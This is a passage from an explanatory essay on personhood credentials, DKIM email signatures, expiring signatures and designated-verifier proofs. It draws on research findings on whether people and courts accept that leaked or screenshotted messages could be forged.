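But a fabrication can spread without fake accounts. Real people can pass on a video because they believe it or find it funny, and they would all qualify for a credential. The blogger could also let an AI system write everything on his verified account. Adler and colleagues accept these limits and expect credentials to reduce the scale of deception, not to remove AI from a platform.

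A verified account could even make the hotel video more convincing. The label means only that a person is behind the account, but some readers may think somebody has checked the post, much as people misread provenance labels.

A personhood credential does not help Ana prove anything about the video, because it contains no information about where she was on 3 March or whether she took a bribe. If she denies the accusation from an anonymous verified account, readers learn only that a human wrote the denial. The writer could be a friend of hers or the blogger playing a trick. To show that she wrote the denial, Ana has to use something with her name on it, such as her digital driving licence.

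Adler and colleagues describe the same limit from the perspective of a hypothetical company that makes video avatars and wants to stop customers from impersonating other people. The company cannot use a personhood credential to check whether customers are using their own faces. The credential can only help it keep out customers who have already been caught using someone else's.

### Rented and stolen credentials

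People who need money might rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open many accounts, just as companies now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Service-specific codes make this less profitable because each rented credential opens only one or a few accounts at each service.

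A live face check makes lending a credential harder too, but someone willing to rent one out may also be willing to look into the camera. The service would have to repeat the check at unpredictable times so that the lender had to be available for each one, and Ana would face the same interruptions.

Theft is worse for the victim. If someone uses Ana's phone to register at the forum, her code is already on file when she tries to join. The forum cannot easily tell which of them is the rightful holder, because the system hides both their identities. If the thief breaks the rules and the forum blocks the code, Ana is shut out for something she did not do. The World ID upgrade of April 2026 addresses part of this problem. It adds ways to recover an account and replace keys that someone may have stolen, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*.

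A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist and sell them to the blogger. This is hard to detect because services see only anonymous proofs. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, but a platform would also need to be ready to stop accepting all of an issuer's credentials, including those held by honest people.

### People who cannot enrol

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees often lose theirs. Biometrics help some of them but exclude others. One of Ide and Sharma's participants said construction work had worn his father's fingerprints until they were hard to read. A hostile government could keep scanners out of the country or deny credentials to its critics.

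Others could enrol but would rather not, and not having a credential may come to count against them. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might discount their posts or even label them disinformation. Adler and colleagues also expect unraveling among AI agents, the programs that act on a person's behalf, and the same could happen among human accounts.

The target of a forged deportation order may well have no passport and therefore no credential. If she says online that the order is fake, her post will lack the label that the forger's post has.

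## Proofs that convince one person and cannot be passed on

Ana wants everyone to be able to check her signature if she publishes a denial of the bribery story, but not if she tells her manager in confidence that she was at the clinic. Anyone can check an ordinary digital signature in both cases, so the manager, or anyone who broke into his email, could prove to the blogger that the message was hers.

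### Leaked emails that anyone can verify

Most emails carry a signature of this kind, usually without the sender knowing. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message and the receiving server checks the signature. This helps stop spammers from faking a sender's address. The check happens within minutes, but the signature can stay in the mailbox for years.

In 2016 WikiLeaks published about 58,000 emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign suggested that someone had doctored them. *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) recounts how security researchers then used DKIM signatures to show that the signed emails were unaltered. A DKIM signature identifies a mail server, so it doesn't prove who wrote an email, but few people will believe that a stranger wrote years of someone's correspondence.

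In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then sign an email that appeared to date from years ago, so an old signature would no longer prove that an email was genuine. *DKIM* (diziet, 2023) announced a tool that automatically replaces keys and publishes the old ones for people who run mail servers.

The main objection is that verified leaks can serve the public. In 2018, the Associated Press used DKIM to check leaked emails linking Russian officials to a lawyer who had met Donald Trump Jr. Green answers that the same signatures give people an incentive to steal private emails for blackmail. Reporters can also verify important documents in other ways, as they did with handwritten letters, though this takes longer and sometimes fails.

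Publishing old keys can also hurt targets of fabrications, because the blogger could use one to put a valid signature on a forged email from Ana to the contractor. An expert would know that the signature proved nothing, but the blogger's readers might not.

### Signatures that expire

*KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) describes two ways to make email signatures expire soon after delivery. In the first, also called KeyForge, a mail server has a separate key for each 15-minute period over two years. It publishes each secret key shortly after its period ends, so anyone can forge a signature on an email about half an hour after it was sent. The keys form a tree in which a day's key generates the keys for its 96 periods, and a year's key generates those for its months. The server can therefore publish a few keys from high in the tree, totaling less than 4 KB, instead of a list that grows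 to megabytes.

The delay has to be long enough for emails to arrive. To choose it, Specter and colleagues measured delivery times in the emails WikiLeaks published from the account of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman. Of 48,246 emails with usable times, 47,349 (98%) arrived in under 12 minutes.

The second system, TimeForge, replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a valid signature on this email, or I know an official time-stamp from at least 15 minutes later." When the email arrives, no such time-stamp exists yet, so the proof must rest on a real signature. Once the time-stamp is public, anyone can make the same kind of proof for any email. Nobody has to remember to publish keys, but the proof is 841 bytes, compared with 256 for a usual DKIM signature, and takes about 25 times as long to make.

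Neither system stops a thief who watches a mailbox live and publishes each email before its signature expires. An extension, KeyForge+, lets people ask a mail server for a forged email from one of its users, addressed only to themselves. The thief could have requested any email he publishes, so its signature doesn't prove that it is real. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) points out that this defence could fail if the server logs requests for forgeries separately from real emails and a court demands the logs.

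### Convincing only the manager

An "or" statement can also restrict a proof to one person from the start. In 1989 the cryptographers David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen proposed signatures that nobody could check without the signer's help. Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) explain that this did not always work, because other people could secretly take part in the check through the person the signer was dealing with, so the signer could not tell who was being convinced.

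*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) shows how to make a proof that convinces only one person, by naming that person inside the proof. In one of its examples, an election, a voter should be able to confirm that the count includes his vote, but a person threatening him should not be able to make him prove how he voted.

Suppose Ana's manager insists on knowing where she was on 3 March. Ana could convince him like this:

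1. The manager gives Ana his public key and proves that he knows the matching secret key.
2. Ana's phone makes a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I have a signed record that I was at the clinic at 21:00 on 3 March, or I know my manager's secret key."
3. The manager's phone checks the proof. He knows that he didn't make it himself and trusts that nobody else has his key, so the part about the clinic must be true.
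4. If he forwards the proof to the blogger, the blogger learns nothing about Ana. The manager does know his own secret key, so he could have made the proof without her.

This holds even if the manager hands the blogger his secret key, since he could still have made the proof first.

### How the manager could fake the proof

The method relies on a commitment that only the manager can reopen to a different number. Suppose his secret key is 3 and his public key is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. To commit to a number *w*, Ana picks a random number *r* and calculates

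*c* = 2<sup>*w*</sup> · 8<sup>*r*</sup> mod 23

With *w* = 5 and *r* = 4, *c* is 18. The manager knows that 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>, so he can write the formula as 2<sup>*w* + 3*r*</sup>. Any pair with *w* + 3*r* = 17 gives the same result, so he could claim that *w* was 8 and *r* was 3. Ana doesn't know his secret key, so with numbers of realistic size she could not find a second pair.

In many zero-knowledge proofs, the prover sends a first message, receives a random challenge and has to answer it. A prover who knew the challenge in advance could choose a first message to suit it and "prove" something false. When nobody is there to issue the challenge, the prover usually has to compute it by hashing the first message, because the hash can't be predicted before the message is chosen.

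Jakobsson and colleagues use the hash plus *w* as the challenge and include the commitment *c* in the hash input, so Ana has to fix *w* before she knows the hash. If *w* is 5 and the hash turns out to be 2, she must answer challenge 7. The manager could instead prepare an answer to challenge 10, see that the hash is 2, and open the commitment as *w* = 8, which produces a fake that nobody can tell from a real proof.

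### What the manager can still repeat

The manager now knows about the clinic and can tell people. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that outsiders won't take the checker's word, but Ana's coworkers might well believe him. He just can't use the proof to back up what he says. If he would accept a proof that she was at least 100 km from the hotel, she should offer that instead, without mentioning the clinic.

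Outsiders may also believe the proof if they think the manager is too honest to fake one. Ana can reduce this risk by encrypting the proof so that only he can read it. A hacker who copied the council's files would then get only random-looking data, although the manager could still show people the decrypted version.

A dishonest manager might try to show that he couldn't have faked the proof. He and the blogger could create his key together, each keeping half of the secret. Neither could then forge a proof alone, so the blogger would have reason to believe Ana's. To prevent this, Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that people should have to prove they know their whole secret key when they register it, in a setting where they cannot contact anyone else. The secure hardware in modern processors is a harder problem because, as researchers at Aalto University point out, it can prove to outsiders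 what a device has done. The manager's device could use it to certify that the proof came from Ana without her noticing.

If a disciplinary panel of five is judging Ana, she can address one proof to all of them. The proof convinces each member as long as their own part of the key is safe. It shouldn't convince outsiders, because the five could have faked it together. But outsiders may doubt that five officials would conspire, so they may believe a leaked proof anyway.

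Designated-verifier proofs do not suit ordinary email because the sender may not know whose key to use, as with a mailing list. Ana also cannot use them to convince the strangers who saw the hotel video, because she cannot address a proof to each of them. Her manager could announce that he was satisfied, but the public would have only his word, as with a judge who reads a record in private.

### Whether people accept that a message could be fake

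Signal and WhatsApp leave permanent signatures off messages so that the recipient can tell who sent them but cannot prove it to others. Cryptographers call this *deniability*. It helps people only if those who see a leaked message care that someone could have forged it.

Reitinger and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans to imagine that they were jurors in a governor's bribery trial. The main evidence was a screenshot of a text message. In the first of two surveys, 600 people each saw one of six defences:

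| Defence | What participants were told or shown |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | "This text message screenshot is fake" |
| Experts, in technical language | No cryptographic proof shows who wrote the message |
| Experts, in plain language | The same point without the jargon |
| Forgery tool exists | The governor's app lets users edit any chat, with a silly fake as an example |
| Forgery tool to try | The same, with a working editor |
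| Fakes sent in advance | The governor's staff regularly mixed fake messages with real ones |

Of the participants who saw only a denial, 66% thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, although about 70% of all participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could. One in ten of those who saw only a denial said it made them more inclined to believe the accusation. For each of the other defences, between 13% and 29% of those who saw it believed the accusation.

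The working editor did best. In the second survey it was significantly more persuasive than the experts, but hardly better than just telling people that such a tool existed. Some participants found sending fakes in advance suspicious in itself.

This is encouraging for someone targeted by a forged message, because they can show how easy it is to fake one without revealing anything private. But the evidence mostly created doubt. Even with the working editor, only 34% thought the governor was innocent, and a guilty governor could have used the same defence. Participants also knew nothing else about him, whereas Ana's colleagues already have opinions about her.

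Real courts seem less persuaded by the possibility of forgery. Collins and colleagues searched Swiss criminal decisions in French and Italian and found 140 that used WhatsApp conversations as evidence. Only two involved a dispute over who had written the messages, and the judges rejected the objection both times. In one, a woman said someone might have altered the messages or the sender's name. The judges found this unconvincing and saw no need to examine the phones. In another case, the judges treated the disappearance of messages from the defendant's phone as a further sign of guilt.

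*Cryptographic Deniability* (Yadav, Gosain and Seamons, 2023) similarly found no American court case involving WhatsApp that considered deniability. In its survey of 664 Americans, about 60% wanted only messages that their authors cannot disown, and 13% wanted only deniable ones.

Collins and colleagues conclude that messaging apps should either make deniability practical or stop advertising it. They suggest that Signal let users edit the messages stored on their own phones, including those they received. Everyone would then know a screenshot proves little. They acknowledge that this could make it harder for victims of abusive messages to prove who sent them.

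In *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, Leiken and Park (2025) disagree that the court cases show a failure. They argue that witnesses can lie and people can forge letters, yet courts have always admitted testimony and letters and looked for other evidence of whether to believe them. If Ana had a concrete reason to call a message fake, such as its absence from her own phone, a court could investigate and call experts. The mere possibility of forgery should not be enough to exclude a message, or hardly any evidence would be admissible. Their argument is persuasive for trials, but people who share screenshots online rarely investigate them.

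### Signing every genuine statement

Ana might try the opposite approach and announce that she signs everything she writes, so that people can treat anything unsigned as fake. As with photographs, this works only if she signs nearly all of it, which she might do for statements she wants people to believe. If she signs 99% of her public announcements, and forged ones are as common as genuine ones, an unsigned letter of resignation has only about a 1% chance of being genuine.

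The same habit is useless against a forged message asking the contractor for cash. If Ana really were taking bribes, she would leave her signature off such messages on purpose. The genuine ones would all be unsigned, just like the forgeries, so the missing signature would leave the chance that the message is genuine at 50%.

Signing everything also means that anyone who steals Ana's private messages can prove they are hers. She could use signatures that expire, but a forger could then add one to a fake message with an old date.

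| How Ana signs a message | Can she disown a forgery? | Can a thief prove that a stolen message is hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Only by other means | Not from a signature |
| Permanent signature | Yes, if people would expect her to have signed it | Yes, for years |
| Signature that expires | Only until it expires | Only if he can show that he had it before it expired |
| Proof for one recipient | Only to that recipient | Not normally |

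No row gives Ana both kinds of protection with everyone. Specter and colleagues want people to choose when others can prove what they wrote, instead of leaving that to email servers. Ana could put a permanent signature on her public denial and leave it off her private messages. Leaving it off would protect her if someone stole those messages, but she would have no way to prove that a forged one was not hers.
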